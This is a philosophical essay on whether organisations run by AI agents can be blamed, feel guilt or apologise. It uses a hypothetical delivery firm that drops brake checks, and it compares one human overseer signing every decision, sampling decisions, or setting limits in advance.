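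Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, uses Kant's ethics to reach a similar conclusion about companies. Hess tests them against three increasingly strict standards. A company meets the first if it can act on principles that everyone could follow and can treat people as ends in themselves. The second also requires it to give itself those principles and act out of respect for the moral law. The third requires it to draw on insights from empathy, as far as these are necessary. Hess argues that companies can meet all three without phenomenal consciousness.

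An all-AI firm may have trouble meeting the third standard. A hospital can learn from a nurse that its new visiting hours are making parents miserable, and the nurse may have noticed because she felt for them. The delivery firm has no member like her, but it could ask the residents how they feel, or its agents could draw on what people have written about their feelings. The empathy would then come from outside the firm. That may be enough if the standard only requires that somebody's empathy produced the insight, but not if someone in the firm has to empathize with the residents to understand their answers.

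### Could a group feel something as a whole?

Collins assumes that a group can get feeling only from its members. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, suggests that a group might instead get it from how it is organized. Materialists hold that people are conscious because their matter is organized in the right way, so they should accept that aliens who behave much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies were very different.

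Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths, make good conversation and love Shakespeare. Instead of neurons, their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects, none of which knows anything about Shakespeare. He also imagines clever squid-like creatures that think with a thousand detachable limbs, which stay in contact by light signals while they roam the sea. If both species are conscious, a conscious being can have other animals as parts, and its parts can be separated in space. Rabbits are presumably conscious too, so a conscious being needn't be very clever. The United States takes in information, responds to it and regulates itself, so Schwitzgebel concludes that, if materialism is true, the country probably has experiences of its own beyond those of its citizens. He admits that this conclusion is bizarre, but points out that much of physics is too.

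The example of the mammoths with insects inside them is more relevant to the delivery firm than the example of the United States. One of these mammoths could presumably feel guilty about breaking a promise, though no insect inside it knows what a promise is. Its guilt would come from how the insects are organized. If that is possible, the firm might feel guilt that none of its agents can feel.

List tentatively argues that group agents have no experiences. His argument relies on Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which is controversial and holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. When one system is part of another, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. If a country's citizens are each far more tightly integrated than the country is, then on this theory the country has no experiences of its own.

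Schwitzgebel had already objected that Tononi's theory has a strange consequence. If a country held a big enough election with enough questions on the ballot, it might integrate more information than any voter's brain. One more postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness, although they would go on talking and behaving as before. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), Kammerer proposes another way to deny that groups are conscious. Schwitzgebel answers in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that Kammerer's principle looks ad hoc and may not even rule out consciousness in existing groups. Kramer argues in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, since groups could in principle integrate enough information, but expects their consciousness to be very different from their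 members'.

These arguments apply differently to a group of AI agents. If the agents are not conscious, the firm has no conscious members to outdo. AI agents can also exchange far more information than people can. The philosopher Bryce Huebner, whom Leffler quotes, suspects that group experience might require connections that human groups could have only with enormous advances in technology. But integrated information theory is about physical causes, not messages. Its defenders think that ordinary digital computers integrate hardly any information in the relevant sense, whatever programs they run, so on that theory the firm probably feels nothing. Theories based only on how a system functions leave more room for the firm to have feelings, though its three agents and one rule form a far simpler system than ten million insects.

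Even a conscious firm might not have moral self-awareness. A rabbit is conscious, but it can't feel guilty about eating someone's lettuces.

### Argument or intuition?

Hardly anyone thinks a satnav is to blame for sending a driver into a river, so the second step of Collins's argument seems right about most machines. But the example supports her argument only if the satnav is blameless because it can't feel, and the reason could instead be that it doesn't understand what drowning is.

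Collins answers that more complex machines understand as much as companies do. But a company may get its understanding from the people in it. Collins reads List and Pettit as holding that groups can't make moral judgments without their members' help. If so, Volkswagen and a robot could work in similar ways and still differ in understanding, because Volkswagen has members who know what fraud is. The robot might then be exempt from blame because it understands too little, and its lack of feeling would be irrelevant.

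A fair test needs a case in which only feeling is missing. Semler describes a zombie that harms someone, knows that this was wrong, explains why, and offers to compensate the victim, but doesn't know what being harmed feels like. Semler sees no good reason to excuse it from blame. Others will say that it is only imitating moral understanding. Intuitions about the zombie are much less firm than those about the satnav, so they are weak evidence for either side.

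Surveys don't settle the question either. List cites a 2007 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, in which participants were much less willing to say that groups have conscious feelings than that they have intentions. A later study suggested that this reluctance varies between cultures. If people blame companies while doubting that companies feel anything, ordinary blame doesn't seem to depend on believing that the target has feelings. But people may not have considered whether these two attitudes are consistent.

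The three reasons Collins gives do amount to more than an intuition about machines. Sparrow's is about punishment, but people deserve blame for plenty of things that nobody should punish, such as forgetting a friend's birthday. The idea that blame aims at remorse fits a quarrel between friends. It fits less well when the wrongdoer is a fraudster who has never felt guilt, since many people would blame him all the more. Collins could say that he is exempt if he really can't feel guilt. But Semler points out that psychopaths may understand morality and not care about it, or may be exempt because they are bad at governing themselves in general. The title of the Shoemaker paper that Collins cites, *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, suggests that a company might deserve blame without being a suitable target for it.

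Her case therefore rests on a view about what blame is for. If blaming someone is partly an attempt to make them feel what they have done, it is pointless to blame a firm in which nothing can feel. If it is a judgment that they knowingly did wrong when they could have done otherwise, it does not obviously require feeling. Semler accepts that she will not persuade people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. The second view seems closer to the truth about deserved blame, because a person can deserve blame that will never move them. But being unmoved by blame is different from being unable to be moved by it, and defenders of the first view will insist on that difference.

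### If the members were conscious

Even if the delivery firm's three agents turned out to be conscious, the firm might not have the capacity that Collins requires. At least one agent would have to be able to feel that the firm had done wrong. Agents that felt only a kind of frustration when a task went wrong would not meet this requirement, just as employees who felt only hunger would not. It would also be hard to know whether the agents were conscious, since models trained on human writing can produce the words "I feel terrible" whether or not they feel that way.

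That feeling would also have to be part of the agent's role. The agents assess risk, cost and legality, so guilt about the people in hospital might fall outside their roles, just as a cleaner's private shame about her employer isn't the employer's shame. The founders could change this by giving one agent the job of considering what the firm has done to others. They may not need to write this into a job description, since Collins counts a group's informal norms and culture as part of what its roles require.

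Agents that could feel guilt and tell right from wrong might well be fit to be held responsible themselves, but they might still be exempt because they lack control, as the hospital's three advisers do. Such an adviser could feel, on the hospital's behalf, that it was wrong to approve a trial. The hospital would then get both its guilt and its moral judgment from someone who is exempt. So Collins's view implies that a group must have members who can feel, but not that those members must be fit for blame.

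This would make blaming the firm more troubling in one respect. If blame works by making a firm feel guilty, one of its agents has to feel that guilt. The agent would suffer for decisions it couldn't control and, unlike the safety manager at Volkswagen, it couldn't resign.

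## Does it make sense to resent such an organization or accept its apology?

One of the people in hospital, a teacher with a broken leg, will probably be angry with the delivery firm before she knows who or what runs it. When she learns that no human decided to stop the brake checks, she may wonder whom she is angry with.

After an explosion on a BP drilling rig in 2010 killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill, people in New Orleans boycotted BP's petrol stations, as Shoemaker (2019) recalls in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*. But BP had sold the stations years before, so the boycott hurt small business owners instead. Shoemaker thinks there was also a deeper problem. Companies seem to deserve blame, but people who blame them angrily are asking for something that no company can give.

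Strawson thought that resentment involves a demand for goodwill. Several later philosophers concluded that to blame someone is to address them, and that blame fits only someone who can understand the demand and answer it. Michael McKenna, whose view Shoemaker describes, compares blame to a conversation. If a friend reads your diary, he shows how little he respects your privacy. Your anger is a reply to that, and he can answer with an apology, an excuse or a shrug. McKenna thinks that only someone who can feel resentment can follow such a conversation, and he strongly doubts that companies can.

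### Thompson's objection

Thompson (2018), in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*, argues that groups of the kind List and Pettit describe cannot have moral emotions, because of the way they form their attitudes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a group forms its attitudes by combining its members' attitudes to propositions and inferring what follows.
2. Beliefs and preferences have propositions as their objects, but guilt, resentment and indignation have agents as theirs.
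3. Nothing follows from an agent, as it does from a proposition.
4. So such a group cannot form guilt, resentment or indignation in the way it forms beliefs and preferences.
5. We have reason not to treat a group without these emotions as a moral agent.

In Pettit's table, a group that accepts P, Q and R can infer "P and Q and R". The delivery firm can likewise accept that it injured the teacher and infer that it owes her money. But guilt is directed at oneself, and the firm can't use itself as a premise because it isn't a proposition.

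According to Piovarchy, Thompson thinks the purpose of blame is to bring wrongdoers to see what they did as their victims see it, which requires them to care. A group can believe that it broke a rule and want to make amends, but Thompson thinks it does so without caring. On this view, we should take Strawson's objective attitude towards the group, as some philosophers think we should towards psychopaths.

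This objection applies whatever a group is made of, so having human members doesn't answer it. Volkswagen employs people who can feel guilty, but on Thompson's view its procedures can't turn their guilt into the company's. Thompson also mentions companies in which different departments settle different premises and the company adopts whatever conclusion follows, much as the delivery firm does.

However, the argument covers only one way of forming attitudes. People don't infer their love for their children from premises, and a group might also come to care about someone without inferring anything. Suppose the firm's agents keep asking how the teacher is recovering and mention her when the firm considers buying cheaper tyres, and the firm gives up savings because of what happened to her. Piovarchy notes that caring might consist in valuing something and acting accordingly, or in what one keeps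 paying attention to. Thompson would probably answer that the firm is still only behaving as if it cared, so the disagreement is about whether caring involves anything more than such attention and behaviour.

### Guilt without the sting

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that companies can have states with the same functions as guilt and indignation. As Shoemaker describes their account, someone who is indignant believes that another agent did wrong, keeps that agent in mind, is inclined to confront or punish them, and calms down if the agent shows guilt or a willingness to change. Someone who feels guilty believes they did wrong, dwells on it, and is inclined to change their ways. Both think their reaction is appropriate.

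In one of Björnsson and Hess's examples, a company discovers that it has been polluting the river next to its factory. It might adopt the official position that it was at fault, discuss the river at every board meeting, pay for the clean-up and replace the machinery. In people, the pain of guilt draws attention to a wrong and gives them a motive to put it right. Björnsson and Hess think a company doesn't need to feel that pain if something else does both.

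LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, notes that people can be indignant about a dictator in a country they have never visited, and finds it hard to imagine a company doing anything equivalent. But a publisher could stop using a printer that mistreats its staff, campaign against it, and end the campaign when the printer reforms. If that isn't indignation, the reason is probably that nobody has to feel anything, and whether indignation requires feeling is the point in dispute.

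Nothing in Björnsson and Hess's list requires a human. But they assume that a company's members supply it with moral reasons, and they suggest that it may have access to more of these reasons than any one member does. The delivery firm can't rely on its agents for moral reasons if they are unable to judge right and wrong. Guilt includes the belief that one did wrong, so the firm needs another way to reach that belief. If it relies on a written rule that it doesn't understand, it won't understand what it is guilty of.

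Hormio objects that Björnsson and Hess make companies too much like machines. If a company cleans up a river only because it once adopted a policy of looking green, it accepts that it caused the pollution but not that it is to blame. Hormio also doubts that a company would spend time thinking through a new kind of wrong if none of its members felt guilty.

That last point is about motivation, and guilt isn't the only possible motive. The founders could require the firm to spend one day a month on the residents' complaints. But if the firm considered the complaints only because of that requirement, Hormio could fairly reply that the firm was just following another procedure.

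### Blame as protest

Piovarchy's own reply to Thompson doesn't depend on what groups can feel. He points out that what we want from someone before we stop blaming them may differ from what made it right to blame them. If the only point of blaming a thief were to make him feel guilty, it would be pointless to blame one who felt guilty the whole time he was stealing, yet he is clearly to blame. People also blame the dead, and politicians on television who will never hear them.

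Piovarchy therefore treats blame as a form of protest. When the teacher blames the firm, she stands up for herself and rejects the attitude expressed by its conduct. She may be speaking to her neighbours as much as to the firm, so her protest can serve a purpose even if nothing in the firm is moved by it.

This fits Piovarchy's view, known as attributionism, that a group is to blame for the objectionable judgments its actions reflect. Such judgments don't have to come from human members. Piovarchy contrasts two companies that poison a river. One knows that its waste will harm people and dumps it anyway, while the other doesn't know its waste is poisonous and has no reason to check. Only the first is to blame, because only it treats the harm as no reason to stop. The delivery firm seems closer to the first company, because its risk agent had estimated the danger and the firm went ahead to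 save money.

On this view, the firm might be to blame even under its original rule, with agents that can't tell right from wrong. That would most directly show that a group can be responsible when its members are exempt, but the inference may be too quick. If a medical form has no space for allergies, its author may think allergies are unimportant, but the form itself doesn't express that view. Similarly, the firm's rule ignored any danger below a set limit, but nobody in the firm chose the limit. The firm itself more plausibly disregards people's safety if it has understood their objections and kept the rule. Piovarchy would probably blame the firm before that point, since he blames even the company whose constitution rules out environmental reasons.

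Shoemaker accepts that some blame is protest but denies that blame is only protest. When a small child does something cruel, parents protest to teach the child better, usually without blaming the child. So the teacher could be right to protest against the firm even if the firm isn't to blame. Piovarchy can reply that the child doesn't yet understand the harm, whereas the firm had an estimate of it.

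He also argues that we can be less careful about blaming groups than about blaming people, because groups can't feel pain. That may be a reason to worry less about the effects of blaming a group by mistake, but it doesn't show that the group deserves the blame. If someone had secretly cut the van's brake lines, it would still be wrong to blame the firm, even if blame couldn't hurt it.

### How people blame companies and machines

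Piovarchy also appeals to the fact that people blame companies much as they blame one another, and often calm down when a company apologizes and changes. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared how people blame humans, companies and machines.

The researchers recruited 614 people in the United States through an online platform and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each person read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either a dry season left many people seriously ill or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered. Participants rated from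 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

Whether Jarvis knew had the largest effect on people's judgments. Stuart and Kneer measured this with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. For blame, it was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.038 for the type of agent. For wrongness, it was 0.189 and 0.001. People blamed the company about as much as the human in every version, but they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four situations. Stuart and Kneer did not replicate an earlier finding by Bertram Malle and colleagues that people blame robots more than humans for certain decisions.

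Oddly, people blamed the robot less when its fertilizer made others ill than when the rain prevented any harm. This difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), so it may not be real. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people look harder for a responsible human once somebody is hurt, which would explain the difference if it is real.

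Stuart and Kneer accept that such findings can't settle whether machines deserve blame. Participants read that the robot knew about the pollution, but not whether it could understand why polluting is wrong, and they may have assumed that it could. If people blame a robot less when more harm results, even though it did the same thing with the same knowledge, their ratings partly reflect their need to find a culprit. The study also can't show how people would react to the delivery firm, because participants probably imagined a company with human staff. Stuart and Kneer propose comparing groups of humans, groups of AIs and mixed groups, but they did not test this.

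They do argue that public opinion often decides who counts as blameworthy, so widespread blame of machines could eventually gain moral and legal significance. Some followers of Strawson would go further and say that being responsible is simply being something that people with properly developed attitudes would blame. Surveys matter more on that view, but the people surveyed would have to know how the robot works. According to Piovarchy, most philosophers think that an agent's own features make it blameworthy, and that people's reactions are at best evidence of those features.

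### Attitudes other than resentment

Even if resentment doesn't fit the delivery firm, other attitudes might. In *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, Knudsen (2023) adapts Shoemaker's idea that there are several kinds of responsibility, each with its own attitudes and requirements.

| What people assess | Attitudes | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Admiration, disdain | Emotions and values that are fairly stable over time |
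| Regard for others | Gratitude, resentment | Empathy and the ability to act on it |
| Judgment | Approval, disapproval | The ability to deliberate and give reasons |

Knudsen uses this to explain attitudes to groups that fall short of full moral agency. People disdain a neo-Nazi rally even though it can't make decisions, and they are grateful to a group of strangers who save a child together. They also disapprove of what Knudsen calls group psychopaths, such as companies that can deliberate but can't respond to moral reasons. Resenting such a company would be inappropriate because it can't show regard for anyone.

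Under its original rule, the delivery firm looks like a group psychopath. It can explain that the risk was under the limit and that the change saved money, and the teacher can disapprove of that reasoning. Someone might object that this is no more than disapproving of a chess program's bad move. Knudsen answers that attitudes like the teacher's treat the group as having a say in how one ought to decide. She would be rejecting the firm's answer to how much danger strangers should have to accept, a question she could also get wrong.

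Much of the rest of the table depends on human members. In Knudsen's account, a rally has values because its members' emotions reinforce one another. When people blame a loosely organized group like this, they also blame its members as parts of it, which makes no sense if the members are exempt. So of the three kinds of attitude, an all-AI firm could most easily merit disapproval of its judgment.

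Hormio thinks the full range of attitudes toward companies can be appropriate, but only because of the people in them. Hormio describes former students who gave their old university a bench in gratitude decades after leaving. They no longer had personal ties to anyone who worked there, so they were grateful to the university itself. If the university had no members who were moral agents, their gratitude would be more like a sailor's gratitude to a sturdy ship, unless the university as a whole could do what Hormio thinks requires such members.

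### Volkswagen's apology

In a full apology, the wrongdoer usually admits the facts, accepts fault, shows remorse, commits to change and repairs the damage as far as possible.

Volkswagen did some of these things better than others. It had sold about eleven million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only then. Researchers reported suspiciously high emissions in 2014, but the company gave American regulators other explanations for more than a year before admitting the truth in September 2015.

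Volkswagen was even less steady about accepting fault. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had broken people's trust, then resigned, saying he knew of no wrongdoing on his part. The head of its American business said the company had "totally screwed up", but a few weeks later he told Congress that a couple of software engineers were behind it. In January 2016 Winterkorn's successor told an American radio station that Volkswagen hadn't lied, then gave a second interview to repair the damage. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States the following year.

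As for change and repair, Volkswagen accepted an independent monitor for three years and bought back or modified hundreds of thousands of cars in the United States. These measures helped its customers more than they helped the people who had breathed the fumes.

It is harder to say whether Volkswagen showed remorse. Winterkorn may have felt terrible, but it's unclear whether he felt that way on his own behalf or the company's. According to Collins, an employee's guilt can be the company's own only under certain conditions.

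An apology by the Japanese company Mitsubishi shows why remorse can matter. James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, had to work in one of its copper mines in 1944 and 1945, in such bad conditions that many prisoners died of pneumonia. As LeBar recounts, when Japan's ambassador offered a general apology in 2009, Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and left the room. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy privately in Los Angeles. One described specifically how the company had mistreated the prisoners and spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Then all seven bowed. Murphy said afterwards that he hadn't expected so much feeling.

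These executives had not run the mine, so it would have been strange for them to apologize on their own behalf. LeBar, building on an idea of Peter French's, suggests that their remorse counted as Mitsubishi's because the company had authorized them to express it. In his view, only human beings can fill this role. He allows in a footnote that an android like Data in *Star Trek* might one day fill it instead, but thinks nobody yet has a clear idea of how that would work for a company.

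Murphy's reaction is good evidence that the executives' feelings mattered to him, but it doesn't show that Mitsubishi would have been any less to blame for what happened at the mine if the executives had felt nothing.

### The delivery firm's apology

Suppose the delivery firm apologizes to the teacher. If its agents report honestly, it could admit the facts sooner than Volkswagen did, because it could look up which agent reported what and nobody in the firm has a career to protect. It could pay for her treatment, bring back the brake checks and let an outside inspector see its maintenance records. A commitment to change must also bind the firm's later decisions, for example through a rule against dropping the checks again, however much money that would save.

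Accepting fault is more difficult. The firm admits a mistake if it says its estimate was too low, but it admits a wrong if it says it should never have put her at such risk. It can mean the second only if it can judge that what it did was wrong. With its original rule and agents that can't judge right and wrong, the firm can do everything a good insurance company does after an accident, but it can't accept blame.

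The firm also needs someone to speak for it. A customer-service agent might say sorry to everyone who complains because it has learned that people then stop complaining, but that wouldn't be an apology from the firm. The firm apologizes only when it adopts the apology through the procedure that controls the vans, so that it can't disown the apology later. After that, any of the three agents could deliver it. The founders can also apologize, but only for their own part, such as leaving moral questions out of the rule.

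Even then, the teacher may doubt that the firm is sorry. Shoemaker cites psychological research in which sincere remorse predicted forgiveness far better than admitting fault, apologizing, paying compensation or promising to do better. One reason he gives is that remorse is hard to fake, because people are very good at reading one another's faces and bodies. But a language model can write a moving apology in seconds, even for an accident that never happened, so the words alone are almost no evidence of remorse.

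*Corporate Sincerity* offers a test that doesn't mention feelings. It counts a company's apology as sincere if the company means to express that it values something, and if that value, as it actually works in the company, guides what the company says. One could check this by giving the firm the file of an accident that was plainly the injured person's fault. If the firm writes the same regretful letter, its concern for safety isn't what guides its apologies. One could also check whether the teacher's injury affects later decisions that nobody outside the firm will notice, such as which tyres it buys.

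Passing these tests would show that the firm stands by its words, but not that it feels remorse in Shoemaker's sense, which includes the pain of seeing what you did through your victim's eyes. If nothing in the firm can feel, it cannot have this kind of remorse, however well it behaves. Many human companies' apologies also lack such remorse, because lawyers write them and nobody involved feels much.

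The teacher can accept an apology without forgiving the firm. She can take the money, believe the promise and ask for nothing more, as people often do with neighbours they dislike. If Shoemaker is right that forgiveness responds to remorse, the teacher has no good reason to forgive a firm that can't feel any. She could still reasonably accept its apology and let go of her anger if the firm understands what it did to her and has changed as a result. But if the firm can't judge that it did anything wrong, she is accepting only a settlement.

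## Do a few human members make a mostly-AI organization fit for blame?

Suppose the founders want the firm to be able to offer the teacher more than a settlement, so they hire Ruth, who used to manage a bus depot and can tell right from wrong. The firm is now a mixed group of one person and three AI agents, and we still assume the agents are exempt. Whether hiring Ruth makes the firm fit for blame depends largely on her job, because if she only washes the vans, her conscience affects the firm's decisions no more than a neighbour's would.

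In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects many organizations to become mixed groups soon. A future Boeing, for example, might have AI engineers, mechanics, managers and quality inspectors working alongside people. Like Pettit, Storrs-Fox thinks a company staffed by people can grasp moral matters through its members, much as it builds planes through them. He thinks taking on AI agents doesn't automatically remove this grasp, because the remaining people can still supply it.

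He adds that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could have applied its moral understanding to that action, and a mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in causing the action. Suppose a future Boeing employs a hundred conscientious people in its pensions office, while AI agents alone decide how to fasten the doors of its planes. On this view, Boeing could be culpable for cheating its pensioners but not for a door that comes off in flight.

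So a mixed group can be fit to be held responsible in general but not be to blame for much of what it does. A company might exploit this by moving its people out of the decisions most likely to go wrong. But if people decided to move them, de Haan's point about the drunk driver seems to apply, and we can trace blame for the loose door back to that decision. We can't do this with the original delivery firm, because it never had any people to move.

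Storrs-Fox didn't say exactly which roles people have to fill and left that for later work. His website lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review.

### Why not blame only the people?

The human members of a mixed group may not form a group agent of their own that we could blame instead of the mixed group. Storrs-Fox compares them to the left-handed employees of a company, who probably don't form a group agent because nothing coordinates them apart from the company as a whole. They have no goals as left-handers and do nothing together. It is hard to see how they would become a group agent if AI agents took over all the right-handers' jobs. The mixed group may therefore be the only group agent there is to blame.

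This works well when the people are scattered through the organization, such as a mechanic, two accountants and a lawyer who have never met. It works less well for an all-human board that meets every month and directs a workforce of AI agents, since the board has its own procedure and may well be a group agent itself. Storrs-Fox can accept this exception because he makes the claim about many mixed groups, not all. Ruth is the only human in the delivery firm, so it has no human group to blame.

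We could still blame people individually. Storrs-Fox thinks this can leave something out, citing Britain's National Health Service, which gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing the risk. Many of those involved contributed little, worked under pressure or understood only part of what was happening. He thinks only the British state may be fully culpable for harm on that scale. A sceptic can reply that terrible harm doesn't always come with an equal amount of blame, as when a hurricane causes it. That reply is less convincing when an organization knew of the danger and went ahead.

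*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) takes the opposite view, that responsibility for decisions involving AI must go entirely to the human moral agents. It compares AI systems to the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, which let the organization do more without taking on any of its responsibility. This fairly describes an office where officials decide who gets a permit and software sends out the letters. But the delivery firm's agents make decisions as well as carrying them out, and Ruth may know nothing about most of them. She wouldn't deserve blame for everything the agents do, even if it would be convenient to make her answer for it.

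### Can machines have a share of the blame?

Other philosophers have instead tried to assign some responsibility to machines. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* describes Christian Neuhäuser's proposal that people and machines acting together can form a hybrid agent, a collective that meets the conditions for moral agency. The machines, as relatively autonomous parts of this agent, would then bear some responsibility for their contribution to what it does.

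Neuhäuser also wrote about responsibility networks, in which many parties are responsible for different things. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) applies this idea to road traffic, where the parties include drivers, car owners, manufacturers, programmers and pedestrians. Each is responsible only as far as it has the necessary capacities, such as judgment and the ability to communicate. A self-driving car has too little of these capacities to be responsible for anything, but others can be responsible for it, so a machine can belong to the network without sharing the blame.

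Hakli and Mäkelä reject hybrid responsibility altogether. Their historical argument is meant to show that robots can't be moral agents, and they add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either. That seems right, since someone who isn't fit for blame at all isn't fit for a tenth of it. *Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018) criticizes three ways of arguing that machines do have a share, and it is easy to think of counterexamples to each:

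- **Degrees.** The properties that responsibility requires come in degrees, so a machine that has them to some degree is responsible to some degree. But a two-year-old understands a little about harm and isn't even slightly to blame for causing it.
- **Gaps.** People can't take all the responsibility for some harms, so machines must take the rest. But perhaps nobody has the rest.
- **Extended agency.** A person and a machine together make up a larger agent, so the machine shares in that agent's responsibility. But a thief's hand is part of the thief, and no part of the blame belongs to the hand.

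The mixed group might still be to blame. If responsibility can be non-distributive, the delivery firm could be to blame even though its AI agents have no share. Hakli and Mäkelä also deny that mixed groups can be responsible, but they doubt that even groups of people can be responsible in their own right. Anyone who blames Volkswagen itself already disagrees with them about groups, and would want a further reason to treat mixed groups differently.

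Hakli and Mäkelä do accept that a machine can help to make someone a moral agent. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025), written with Telakivi and Kokkonen, they imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and so often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him take them into account, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he wasn't before. They also imagine Reko, who uses an app that plans his day and suggests what to write to people, until his choices are no longer really his own and he is less of a moral agent.

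Telakivi and colleagues distinguish these cases from groups because the helmet, unlike the delivery firm's agents, has no autonomy. But Ruth could still end up like either man. An agent that points out which streets always get their parcels last would help her notice unfairness, as the helmet helps Riku. If the agents also drafted her opinions and she got used to accepting them, she would be more like Reko, and the firm would lose the moral judgment it hired her for.

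### One person and 10,000 decisions

Suppose the firm makes 10,000 decisions a day, most of them about routes, loads and repairs, and a person needs three minutes to think properly about each. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day. Ruth works eight hours, so the firm would need 63 people like her. The founders instead consider having her sign every decision, review a random sample, or set the moral limits that every decision must stay within and revise them when necessary.

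| Ruth's job | What she does in an eight-hour day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Signs 10,000 decisions before they take effect | 2.9 seconds |
| Sampler | Reads 160 decisions after they take effect | 3 minutes |
| Limit-setter | Rules on 16 hard cases before they take effect | 15 minutes |
| | Reads 40 past decisions | 3 minutes |
| | Revises the limits | 2 hours in all |

### Signing everything

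The signer formally has the most power, because nothing happens without her, but in 2.9 seconds she can hardly read a proposal's title. Giving her more time would help less than one might expect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who oversee automated systems. People who approve one request after another tend to stop paying attention. They often accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own view. Long use of automation can also weaken the skills people need to catch its mistakes. So even 63 signers with three minutes for each decision might miss a good deal.

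Whether the firm could still have applied Ruth's moral grasp to the decision to stop the brake checks depends on how the proposal was presented to her. She could have read any one proposal carefully, but not all of them. A lifeguard who can reach any one of ten drowning swimmers, but not all ten, isn't to blame for the nine he doesn't save. He would be to blame if he ignored a child drowning beside him to watch strong swimmers far away. Likewise, if the proposal was titled "Stop checking brakes", Ruth had a chance to notice it, and the firm had some capacity to judge it. If it was number 6,212 in a list of maintenance codes, she had practically no chance of noticing it, and the firm had practically no capacity to judge it.

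In the second case, the firm has gained someone to blame but no moral grasp of what it did. She deserves some blame if she let people believe she was checking the decisions, but that is a different wrong from putting strangers in danger. She may well be blamed for the danger too. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) mentions the worry that a person in such a position becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an AI system's failures as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think often makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human does, much as "greenwashing" makes a company sound clean.

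The founders could easily improve Ruth's job as signer by separating policy changes from routine decisions. If the firm changes its policies only five times a day, she could spend an hour on each change and sign nothing else. She would then almost certainly have read the proposal about the brakes, and if she had approved it to save money, the firm would have gone ahead knowing what was wrong with it. But she would not see the other 9,995 decisions.

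### Reviewing a sample

The sampler gives proper attention to 160 decisions a day, or 1.6% of the total, so there is a 98.4% chance that the proposal about the brakes isn't among them. Even if it is, she reads it after the checks have stopped, so the firm can use her judgment only to decide whether to restart them.

She does better with wrongs that the firm repeats. Suppose 50 decisions a day tell drivers to leave the quiet streets until last. Her sample has about a 55% chance of including at least one on a given day, and about 98% over five working days. But she reads 800 decisions in those five days, and on average only four concern the quiet streets. Each looks harmless, since somebody has to come last. She would probably need a record sorted by street to see that the same people always do.

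If she notices, and the firm's procedure makes it act on her findings, the firm can be to blame for every delivery it treats unfairly from then on, but it would be harsh to blame it for those in the first week. If no agent opens her reports, the firm hasn't gained any moral judgment from her, however good they are.

Sampling makes blame depend oddly on luck. Whether the firm can reconsider the proposal about the brakes depends on whether it happens to be in the sample, so two equally careless firms could differ in blame because of a random number. It seems more sensible to ask whether the firm could have sent the proposal to Ruth under a reasonable procedure, and whether anyone in the firm could see that its actual procedure was unreasonable. Ruth could see this, so if she knew that nobody reviewed policy changes, the firm could have used her judgment to correct the procedure.

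### Setting the limits

The third job comes from a different idea of oversight. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she had to approve each reply, but she would miss much of what matters to her if she looked only at overall patterns. So she writes what they call a normative agenda in advance, a set of rules, values and constraints that includes when the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reviews what the agent did and why, and improves the agenda.

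Ruth could do this for the delivery firm. She might require her approval for any change that would put people in more danger without their agreement. The brake proposal would then come to her as one of the day's hard cases, and she would have fifteen minutes to think about it. The agents would apply her limits in the other 9,984 decisions without her, but her judgment would still affect what happens, because they would have decided differently under different limits.

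The founders could have written the same limits before they left, but a firm that only follows a rule-writer's instructions doesn't understand them. Ruth stays, and the firm's procedure makes her rulings its own. When a resident objects that it is unfair to make her street wait every day, Ruth can see the point and add a limit on how often any street comes last. The firm can therefore respond to a new reason, which it couldn't do with a fixed rule. Its agents' inability to judge right and wrong also matters less, as long as the right cases reach someone who can.

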